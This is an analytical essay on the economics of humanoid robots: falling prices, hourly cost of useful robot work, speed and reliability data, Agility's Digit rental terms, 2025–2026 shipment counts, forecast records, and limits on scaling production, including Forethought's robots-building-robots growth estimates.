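In August 2026, Zhao Tongyang, the chief executive of the Shenzhen humanoid maker EngineAI, claimed that a general-purpose humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan ($15,000), while comparable robots cost more than 1 million yuan three years earlier, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). He was referring to robots for factories and homes, not low-cost toys.

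If output doubled every six months, as Denain and Rivière estimate, it would double six times in three years, and a tenfold fall over that period would imply a learning rate of about 32%. That is far above the 11% to 12% calculated from Unitree's accounts for the price of its humanoids. Part of the gap comes from the starting point of a million yuan. Unitree's first humanoids sold for 593,400 yuan in 2023, and starting from that price lowers the rate to 26%.

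It is also unclear whether Zhao meant the price or the maker's cost. A price of 100,000 yuan is believable for a medium-sized robot, because the basic G1 sells for less. As a maker's cost, it would cover about 57 kg of robot at Unitree's cost per kilogram. For a full-size machine with capable hands, that cost would be remarkably low, below Roland Berger's estimate for 2035 even at the volumes it expects by then. Outsiders would need the robot's weight, its equipment and a set of accounts to tell which of these Zhao meant.

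Unitree's later results suggest that prices are again falling faster than costs. 胡 reports that some humanoid models became cheaper in 2026 and that Unitree's rival AgiBot shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of the year. Unitree's gross margin across all products fell from 58.4% to 50.6% over the first three quarters, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). If unit costs stayed the same, a 16% price cut would produce that fall. A change in the mix of products could also explain some of it, but a learning curve fitted to 2026 prices will probably reflect competition as well as experience.

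## From purchase price to the cost of an hour of useful work

An employer compares a robot with a worker by the hour, so a forecaster has to turn the purchase price into an hourly cost. That takes assumptions about how long the robot lasts, how fast it works and how much human help it needs. The cost of a useful hour is

(P ÷ L + I ÷ L + U + E + C + S) ÷ (v × r)

P is the purchase price, I is the installation cost and L is the number of hours the robot runs over its life. U, E, C and S are the hourly costs of upkeep, electricity, computing and human supervision. v is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's, and r is the share of its work that it completes without failure. Dividing by r accounts only for the robot time wasted on failures, so the cost of the time people spend fixing them belongs in S.

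Suppose a $10,000 robot runs 4,000 hours a year for three years. The hardware costs $0.83 an hour. If the robot works at a third of human speed, it needs three hours to do one hour of human work, so the hardware costs $2.50 per useful hour. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $3 per robot hour, or $9 per useful hour, for a total of $11.50. Halving the robot's price cuts that total by $1.25, or about a tenth.

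Todd's estimate of 80 cents an hour for a $10,000 robot included upkeep, electricity and software but not a supervisor, and he assumed the robot ran day and night.

### When the purchase price matters most

The table varies the price and the number of robots per supervisor, and keeps the other assumptions.

| Robot price | Robots per supervisor | Hardware per useful hour | Supervision per useful hour | Total | Saving if the price halves |
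|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | $2.50 | $90.00 | $92.50 | 1% |
| $10,000 | 10 | $2.50 | $9.00 | $11.50 | 11% |
| $10,000 | 50 | $2.50 | $1.80 | $4.30 | 29% |
| $100,000 | 10 | $25.00 | $9.00 | $34.00 | 37% |
| $100,000 | 50 | $25.00 | $1.80 | $26.80 | 47% |

Hardware and supervision cost the same when a robot's purchase price equals $360,000 divided by the number of robots per supervisor. That is $36,000 at ten robots per supervisor and $7,200 at fifty. Above that price, hardware costs more than supervision.

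A change in purchase price has a larger effect if upkeep rises and falls with the price. Under Todd's assumption that annual upkeep costs a third of the purchase price, halving the price of the $10,000 robot cuts the total by 18% instead of 11%. Doubling the robot's speed would halve the total in every row, but it wouldn't change these percentages because it would halve every cost equally.

Price matters a lot in an estimate from General Robots, a blog by a roboticist who spent eight years on general-purpose robots at Google X. He assumes a $60,000 humanoid that lasts three years, with one remote operator for every 50 robots. With repairs and supervision, the robot costs $26,000 a year, or about $10.40 an hour if it runs eight hours a day, six days a week. He also assumes that it works at a third of human speed and stands idle 15% of the time because it can't switch to other tasks. This raises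 the cost of an hour of useful work to about $37, compared with $30 for a warehouse worker.

Halving the robot's price would save 38% and bring the cost below the worker's. He thought a $30,000 humanoid was nearly impossible, though Unitree already makes smaller, less capable ones for about $9,200. His company makes wheeled robots that compete with humanoids, which may have influenced his view.

### Speed and reliability

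Epoch AI's review of what autonomous robots can do finds that they typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people. Epoch AI doesn't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but long hours largely make up for slowness only at the fast end of that range. In 20 hours, a robot at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, while a robot at a tenth of human speed does only two. Longer hours also don't make supervision cheaper if someone has to watch the robot the whole time.

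Results from factories fall within the same range. Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for sewing. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a 97% success rate for one type of fabric. The company's chief executive puts the robots' efficiency at 20–30% of a person's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026).

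The last column of the table divides 1 by the product of speed and success rate, which gives the robot hours needed for one hour of useful work. All the rows except Aitu's use figures from Epoch AI's review.

| Task and maker | Speed relative to a person | Success rate | Robot hours per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items (Amazon) | nearly 100% | over 99% | about 1 |
| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 60% | 99.4% | 1.7 |
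| Handling fabric pieces (Aitu) | 20–30% | 97% | 3.4–5.2 |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | 25% | 95% | 4.2 |
| Turning a key in a lock (Physical Intelligence) | 20% | 52%, averaged over a set of tasks | 9.6 |
| Folding jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 10% or less | 75% | 13 or more |

Most of these figures come from the robots' makers, and the conditions differ. DYNA's robot ran for 24 hours without help, while Figure's result comes from a one-hour demonstration. Amazon's robot is a fixed arm that works in an area closed to people. A robot can even be faster than a person if the job is narrow enough. Xinhua describes one that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a person.

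Epoch AI considers transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining, to be the main bottleneck. *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) reviewed the public results of the leading robot models and found success rates above 99% only for narrow, repeated tasks such as folding napkins. The rate was 56% for household tasks in homes the robot had never seen.

Success rates also determine how many robots one person can supervise. If a robot attempts 60 tasks an hour and a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, a robot with a 98% success rate takes up six minutes of human time per hour, so one person can supervise at most ten robots, as in the first example. At 99.9%, one person could supervise 200, and the cost of supervision would fall from $9 to $0.45 per useful hour. In that example, this improvement saves about seven times as much as halving the robot's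 price.

Short trials can't confirm a rate that high. One factory robot completed 2,283 tasks over eight hours without an error, according to its maker. By a standard statistical rule, a flawless run of that length is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 2,283, or about one failure every three hours.

The last few percentage points of accuracy may also be expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how much accuracy a firm should buy. It finds that firms often save most by automating part of a task and keeping people for the rest, because each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The paper tests the model on computer vision, and robots may differ, but the result suggests that some human supervision could remain even when full automation is possible.

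### How many hours a robot works

The best evidence on prices for working humanoids comes from Agility Robotics, a US company whose robot, Digit, carries bins in warehouses and factories. The company filed its terms with regulators before joining the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that a customer can rent the next model, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Buying it costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes, renting costs about $535,000 and buying about $400,000.

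These payments don't depend on use, so the cost per hour depends heavily on how many hours the robot works.

| Hours a year | Renting, per hour | Buying, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 (20 hours every day) | $15 | $11 |
| 4,000 | $27 | $20 |
| 2,400 | $45 | $33 |
| 720 | $149 | $111 |

The first row is close to the $14 an hour that 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) calculates from the monthly fee, compared with the $30.50 that Agility uses for a worker. The last two rows are 钛媒体's estimate of how much Digits have worked. Agility reports 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites. If each site had three to five robots for one to two years, each robot worked about 720 to 2,400 hours a year. The estimate is rough because Agility has not disclosed how many robots each site had or how long they were there, and early trials include a lot of downtime.

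The $14 hourly cost also leaves out speed. At a GXO warehouse in Georgia, Digits moved 100,000 bins in about 17 months, or 196 a day for the whole site. 钛媒体 estimates that one worker could move that many in a single shift. If one Digit does between a fifth and a fifteenth of a worker's output, the cost rises from $14 to between $70 and $210 per hour of useful work, or two to seven times the cost of a worker. No company has published how many bins a humanoid moves in an hour, so 钛媒体 treats the range as a test of assumptions, not a measurement.

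Agility has quoted a cost of $10 to $25 an hour for Digit, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, compared with an entry-level wage of $20 an hour at a South Carolina car-parts factory that uses it. Renting Digit at $8,500 a month would cost $11.60 an hour even if it never stopped, so the low end of that range can't apply to the rental terms. Digit worked two four-hour shifts a day at the factory. If it did so every day of the year, the rental would cost about $35 an hour before any adjustment for speed.

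Analysts' payback estimates are just as sensitive. EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* reports the research firm IDTechEx's calculation that a humanoid could pay for itself in 2026 in about six months under heavy use and 15 months under medium use. IDTechEx's average prices of $114,700 in 2024 and $37,000 in 2030 imply about $79,000 in 2026 if prices fall at a steady rate. To recover that in six months by replacing a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, the robot would have to work at full human speed for 14 hours a day, with no running costs. At a third of human speed, it could not recover the price in that time even if it ran nonstop. IDTechEx regards effective output, more than hardware cost, as the main bottleneck.

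The useful life is another guess. Agility assumes five years, while Todd and General Robots assume three. Buyers can replace a robot before it wears out if better models appear. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that Figure retired the humanoids it had tested at a BMW plant after 11 months. If a buyer ran a $200,000 Digit for 4,000 hours a year and replaced it after one year instead of five, the hardware cost would rise from $10 to $50 an hour.

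A cheaper robot may also not lower the customer's cost per hour. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, describes Agility's rental fee as "comparable to the cost of human labor" in Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). Materials for a Digit 5 cost about $150,000, or 28% of what a customer pays over five years of renting. At 10,000 robots a year, Agility expects materials to fall to about $30,000 per robot and its gross margin to rise from about 50% to 75%. Agility would keep most of the savings unless competitors forced it to lower the fee.

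### Installation and retraining

Installation costs little per hour if a robot keeps the same job for years. Agility's $25,000 deployment fee adds $1.25 an hour over 20,000 hours. If the robot changed jobs every six months and each change cost as much as the first installation, these fees would add $12.50 an hour. For a $10,000 robot working at a third of human speed, that would be $37.50 per useful hour, 15 times the cost of the hardware.

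Sellers reports that employers in one Agility programme pay about $500,000 to test Digit in their own operations, two and a half times the robot's price. Industrial robot arms have shown a similar gap. BCG priced spot-welding installations at $133,000 in 2014, about four times the cost of an average robot.

Voigt and Haddadin's experiments suggest that setting up a robot arm can be much quicker. They built the physics of contact, such as friction and the force needed to push a plug fully in, into the robot's learning system. The robot succeeded on all 22 of their insertion tasks after less than an hour of practice on each. General learning methods with less of this built-in knowledge had a success rate of 46% at best. In four real assembly jobs, setup took between 15 minutes and two days. If an engineer costs $150 an hour (an invented figure), two working days of setup cost $2,400.

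They project that a two-armed version would produce 150–200% of a person's daily output, but they scaled this up from measurements on one arm, and the system needs to know the target's exact position. Even so, the result is evidence that specialised robots could become cheap to install before general ones do, leaving fewer jobs for humanoids.

### Who buys humanoids now

Most buyers of humanoids so far have had no labour cost to compare them with. Hernández Dalas (2026) reports in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* that research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and commercial uses such as demonstrations another 17.4%. Industry and all other uses made up the remaining 9%. A university that wants a robot to program doesn't mind that it works slowly, so Unitree's growing sales are weak evidence that its robots can do paid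 work cheaply.

Estimates for the whole industry conflict. The market research firm IDC counts nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, Sellers reports, with about 30% going into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. Labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres took the rest. TechNode (2026) reports 19,100 shipped in the same period, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses. Different meanings of "commercial" may explain much of the gap between these shares. IDC found that entertainment and commercial performances were the largest use in 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and a robot that dances at a shop opening could count as commercial in one survey and as an exhibit in the other.

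GXO, a logistics company, is the most informative customer because it has tested several makers' robots. Its chief executive said in August 2026 that the company had run 45 humanoid pilots without yet earning a return, and that a return was probably still years away, 钛媒体 reports. GXO still extended its use of Digit to two more US warehouses in October (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). In November it planned to use up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). 钛媒体 interprets the purchases as a way to gain experience before robots get cheaper and better. Orders like these show that a large employer expects humanoids to become useful, but not that an hour of robot work is already cheaper than an hour of human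 work.

### Software that improves every robot at once

Optimists have a strong reply to these figures. Better software can improve every robot already at work, while lower manufacturing costs make only new robots cheaper. If an update doubled the speed of 10,000 robots working at a third of human speed, the fleet's output would double without any new robots, and the cost of a useful hour in the first example would fall from $11.50 to $5.75. Halving the hardware cost would save only $1.25, and at a 20% learning rate makers would have to double cumulative output about three times to do it.

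Some of the conditions for this already exist. Agility can send new skills to its robots over the internet, according to the investment research firm Sacra, and The Robot Report describes how data from Agility's customer sites feeds back into development. Sharing software also spreads its development cost. Li and colleagues find that the range of tasks worth automating grows sharply when many firms share one AI system.

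Robots can also apply what they learn from one task to others. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Toyota Research Institute compared a robot model trained on broad data with models trained for single tasks. The broad model did as well or better on nearly all tasks in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones.

The strength of this reply depends on whether software is what holds robots back. Some improvements need new hardware. For example, Agility is adding sensors and safety computers to Digit 5, which raises its materials cost from about $125,000 to $150,000. GXO's chief executive has argued that businesses need better robot hands, the subject of *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* (Brady, 2026).

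Training data is also scarce. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* reports that the largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded task attempts, while language models train on trillions of words and word fragments. More working robots would produce more data, but a robot that repeats one task, such as moving bins, mostly produces data about that task.

### The precedent of robotaxis

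Robotaxis are the closest test of this argument, because each company's cars share the same software. Cars were never scarce, and in 2018 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, arranged to buy up to 82,000 of them from Chrysler and Jaguar. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By late 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 cars in service, 3% of that maximum. Tesla had started only a small service in Austin, in June 2025, with an employee in each passenger seat.

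The cost of the car can't explain the delay. The purchase price of a $150,000 robotaxi that runs 12 hours a day for five years comes to less than $7 an hour, far below the cost of employing a US driver. Halving that price would save about $3.40 an hour. Companies had to make the software safe enough to drive with no one at the wheel, and they had to do it one city at a time. Epoch AI notes that commercial robots that navigate on their own still work within geographical limits and sometimes under human monitoring.

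Supervision was expensive too. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers for each car. If each worker were paid $30 an hour for a 40-hour week and each car ran 12 hours a day, the workers would cost about $21 per hour of operation, three times as much as the car itself. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

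Humanoids may spread faster than robotaxis did, because a dropped bin is much less serious than a crash and a factory can keep people away from the robot. But handling objects is harder than driving between them. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass, to use Epoch AI's example. A general-purpose robot also has to learn many more jobs than a robotaxi, which only has to drive.

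### Forecasts of when robots will be capable

Forecasts of general physical ability are scarce, and most published forecasts concern sales or the number of robots in use.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Tesla | Sales of its humanoid to other companies begin around the end of 2027 |
| Gartner, a research firm | Through 2028, fewer than 20 companies use humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains |
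| Lou Lingtong, general manager of Aitu | Coordinated work across several tasks begins to scale between 2028 and 2030 |
| IDC | More than 750,000 humanoids shipped a year by 2030 |
| IDTechEx | About 1.8 million shipped a year by 2036 |
| A McKinsey consultant | 5 million working in factories by 2040, up from about 200 |

Lou's forecast comes closest to giving a date for capability, but it covers only factory work and comes from a company that sells the robots. Even the largest number of robots in the table, five million, would fall far short of widespread deployment. Working 4,000 hours a year at a third of human speed, they would do the work of about 3.3 million full-time employees, in a world with more than three billion workers.

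The record of such forecasts is short and mixed. In April, IDC forecast 510,000 humanoids for 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026), then raised that figure by almost half within about six months. Agility's filings first scheduled the launch of Digit 5 for the end of 2026. By October, the company planned to supply early customers in the first half of 2027 and everyone else at the end of 2027 or in early 2028.

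Forecasts of when machines will master physical skills have tended to be too early. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers led by Katja Grace, the median forecast was a 50% chance that AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker within about six years. Epoch AI's review, written at least three years after that period ended, found that robots were still five times slower than people at folding simple items such as towels, apart from DYNA's machine, and at least ten times slower with jeans. Musk's robotaxi forecast also came true years late and on a far smaller scale than he predicted.

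Forecasts of investment have erred in the other direction. In *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, State of AI examines its prediction that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find paying uses. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI still thinks its doubts about commercial use may prove right, and concludes that a robot forecast should specify whether it concerns ability, repeat use, cost or funding. Investment and shipments can therefore grow for several years before robots do much useful work, so a forecaster who uses either to predict when robots will be capable could be years too early.

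## How fast robot production could grow

Even robots that can do paid work will do little of it until manufacturers have built a great many. Todd forecasts production of a billion robots a year, about 18,000 times the number of humanoids that manufacturers shipped in 2026. The fastest way he gives to reach that number is to convert the world's car factories, which he assumes could produce half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars.

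### Humanoid shipments in 2025 and 2026

No official count of humanoid robots exists, and research firms' estimates for 2025 differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives 16,000, and IDC gives more than 18,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia counted more than 13,000.

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) adds a lower count from Smart Analytics Global and a higher one from a Chinese industry alliance. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

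| Who counted | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |
| IDC | over 18,000 | nearly 25,000 | – |
| Omdia | over 13,000 | – | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | – |
| Chinese industry alliance | – | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – |

Counterpoint and IDC disagree most about small makers. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint estimates about 16,700 robots for the two leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, and about 5,300 for everyone else. IDC estimates 13,600 and about 11,400, respectively. Part of the gap may come from IDC counting wheeled robots as humanoids. Counterpoint's 2025 figure counts installations rather than sales. Its 27% share for Unitree comes to about 4,300 robots, while Unitree's audited accounts record 5,215 sold.

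China's share of humanoid robot shipments depends on whether you count by maker or buyer. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) uses IDC's figure for the share that Chinese customers bought. Chinese companies made about 95% of the robots shipped.

If fourth-quarter shipments matched the third quarter's, Counterpoint's 2026 total would be about 55,000. Its figures imply that shipments doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, in line with Denain and Rivière's six-month doubling. Third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the average of the previous two quarters, which is closer to a doubling every eight months.

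Analysts' forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. In January, Morgan Stanley forecast that 14,000 humanoids would sell in China that year, then doubled the figure and later raised it again, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). By IDC's count, Chinese customers took about 19,000 in the first six months. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports an April forecast by the research firm TrendForce that China's output would grow 94%. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts Chinese output in 2025 at 12,800, so that growth would mean about 25,000 in all of 2026. Chinese makers shipped nearly that many by the end of June. Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 looks slightly low, and Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000, in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), looks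 slightly high.

Tesla, by contrast, fell short of its target. In March 2025, Elon Musk told employees that Tesla hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus humanoids that year. Counterpoint's estimate of Tesla's share implies fewer than 800, and Omdia's count is a few hundred at most. UBTech raised its 2026 target for industrial humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, although it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids in the first half.

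Forecasts of who would buy robots have been less accurate than forecasts of how many they would buy. In January 2026, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72% of installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and warehousing accounted for 18%, while performances, research and data collection accounted for more than 60%. Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. If only the 18% in manufacturing and warehousing count as working robots, 2026 output was about 10,000, and reaching a billion a year would take between 16 and 17 doublings instead of 14.

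### What a tonne of cars leaves out

Much of a car plant's equipment presses, welds and paints large steel bodies, which humanoids don't have. Robot makers need machines that grind small, precise gears, wind motors and calibrate dozens of joints. Converting a car plant gives them a building, a power supply and an experienced workforce, but few of those machines.

Estimating production from floor space gives a much lower figure than estimating it from weight. Denain and Rivière estimate that car factories produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year. They estimate about 0.09 for humanoids, assuming that the US factory where Agility makes Digit reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. At that density, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars a year would produce about 80 million humanoids, a tenth of Todd's figure. The density is unproven, because the Agility factory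 currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. Mature factories might produce more per square foot, but at this density, making a billion humanoids a year would need about 12 times the floor space of all the world's car factories.

Components are a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière divide the world's current output of each part by the number a humanoid needs. The table also shows how much output would have to grow to supply a billion robots a year, even if no other industry used the part.

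| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could supply | Growth needed for a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,000-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 800-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 670-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 270-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 220-fold |

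A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. At the third quarter's pace of growth, humanoid makers would need the world's entire output of planetary reducers by about 2029. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, since making reducers requires micrometre precision but no clean rooms. They think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Their count assumes simple hands, and they warn that designs like Tesla's current one, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, could triple the number of reducers per robot.

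Some inputs that are plentiful today would also run short at a billion robots a year. If each robot had a 2 kWh battery, they would need 2 billion kWh, all of current world output. If each used 2 kg of rare-earth magnets in its motors, they would need 2 million tonnes, several times current world output. Robots that run their AI on board would compete for advanced chips with AI companies, whose orders are already straining the chipmaker TSMC, according to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR.

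One reader of Todd's essay argued that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because an assembly plant depends on several tiers of suppliers. The component figures are consistent with this. He also thought that humanoids are closer to hand-built surgical robots than to cars, and that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The comparison with hand-built robots is already out of date for simple humanoids, because AgiBot had made 20,000 robots by September 2026.

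### Converting a car plant, in 2026 and in wartime

Tesla is converting part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to make Optimus robots. Early in 2026, Musk announced that the company would free the space by ending production of the Model S and Model X. The first production-quality robots came off the line by October, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). That fits Denain and Rivière's estimate that converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months in the United States, where a new factory takes two years or more.

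Reaching high output is taking longer. Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, but Musk said that rate was at least a year away. He expects the scarcest of Optimus's roughly 10,000 parts to limit how fast production grows. By Denain and Rivière's count per robot, the line at full capacity would need six million planetary reducers a year, twice what the world makes. Musk also said the robots still needed better AI, greater reliability and a longer working life. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) notes that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems.

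Todd cites the Second World War as a precedent for a faster conversion. The best-known case is Ford's B-24 bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit. Ford began constructing a new building for it in spring 1941, finished its first complete bombers in autumn 1942, and did not reach its planned rate of about one an hour until 1944. A shortage of workers slowed production, as did design changes, which forced Ford to remake steel dies of the kind it used for car parts. Willow Run produced about 8,700 bombers. Ford needed about three years to reach full output of a machine that another company had designed and was already building.

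Denain and Rivière collected growth rates for whole industries before and after a sudden rise in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
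| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× |

If humanoid production grew for four years as fast as US wartime fighter production, output would multiply by about 60. At the growth rate of US wartime tank production, it would multiply by about 400. Starting from 55,000 humanoids a year, that gives 3.4 million or 22 million a year. A billion a year is about 45 times the higher figure, even though the wartime growth happened when the US government could order companies to switch production and faced almost no limit on spending.

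Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers could produce 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after demand surges, allowing for limits on components and factories. They consider up to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Their estimate excludes any help from advanced AI or from robots building robots.

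### Fourteen doublings

Growing from 55,000 robots to a billion takes 14.2 doublings. How long that takes depends on which past product robots resemble. Forethought says that output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years, but gives no data. Its figure for solar agrees with the records of Lafond and colleagues, in which cumulative output doubled about every 2.2 years. Todd's claim that Tesla more than doubled its car output in many years is too strong. Tesla's deliveries grew by an average of 55% a year, from about 22,500 cars in 2013 to 1.81 million in 2023.

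| Growth rate | Time to double | Years from 55,000 to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| US tanks, Second World War | 5.6 months | 7 |
| Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months | 10 |
| Robot dogs, 2022–2025 | 10 months | 12 |
| Tesla's cars, 2013–2023 | 19 months | 22 |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | about 2 years | 28 |
| A large company growing 30% a year | 2.6 years | 37 |
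| Industrial robot arms, 2022–2025 | 8 years | 116 |

The fast rows describe short periods or small numbers. Humanoids doubled every six months from a base of a few hundred, and Denain and Rivière call that growth anomalous. The slow rows could be too pessimistic, because demand limited sales of solar panels and electric cars, and demand would be far stronger for a robot that did a worker's job for a tenth of the wage. But growth usually slows once a product sells in large numbers. Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly pace only slightly above its 2023 total.

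Widespread deployment would take fewer than a billion robots a year. Doing a tenth of the work of three billion people would take about 450 million robots in use, if each worked 4,000 hours a year at a third of human speed. If output doubled every year and robots lasted three years, that many would be in service when makers were producing about 260 million a year. Output would reach that level after 12 doublings from 2026, only two years before it reached a billion a year.

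### Robots that build robots

All these growth rates come from factories that depend on human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* examines a scenario in which AI-controlled machines can do every physical job, including making more machines. The number of robots could then grow exponentially, and Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways.

Forethought estimates how quickly factories could replace themselves by comparing their output with their capital. US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought writes "billions", evidently by mistake). If all that output were new factories and machines, replacing the existing stock would take about two years. Forethought then assumes that superhuman AI managers would make the process two to four times as fast, which shortens the estimate to a year or less.

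The two-year estimate is a reasonable starting point. It falls to about 1.4 years if new factories add to output as soon as they open, and rises back to 1.8 if a tenth of the capital also wears out each year. But reducing it from two years to one depends entirely on the assumed gain from AI. The calculation also covers only manufacturing, leaving out the mines, power stations and transport that new factories need.

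The other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so it earns $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Including the extra cost of building new factories, and of building them quickly, raises the estimate to one or two years. Replacing engineers and managers with free AI labour lowers it to about one year.

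Forethought gives this estimate less weight, and the robots of 2026 are far from meeting its assumptions. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year at a third of human speed does two thirds as much work as a person and earns about $27,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would take almost four years to pay for itself, longer than the three years Todd expects it to last. Forethought's overall conclusion is an initial doubling time of "a few years, rather than months or decades", which is more cautious than its one-year figure.

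Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, covers the whole economy instead of one sector. In an interview with Forethought, he describes using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. The simplest version has one industry and one equation:

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

Here g is the yearly growth rate, a is the share of output that the industry uses up as materials and energy, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the value of equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year. With the invented values a = 0.5, d = 0.05 and k = 0.65, growth is 69% a year, compounded continuously, and the economy doubles in one year. If each dollar of output needed twice as much equipment, doubling would take two years. A full table has an equation for every industry,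 so a shortage of steel or electricity slows everything that depends on it.

Binder estimates a doubling roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. His table includes suppliers, which answers the objection that factories depend on them. However, his method describes an economy in which all industries expand together, whereas in the early years of a robot boom, reducer makers would have to grow about 2,000-fold while steelmakers hardly grew. The agreement among the three estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three assume that machines can already do the work.

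### How quickly growth could speed up

Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become easier to make. If a robot takes half as much effort to build, the same number of robots can build twice as many new ones in the same time, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought therefore collected estimates of how many times production must double before cost halves. The last column shows these estimates as learning rates.

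| Sector | Doublings of production to halve cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Computer and other hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

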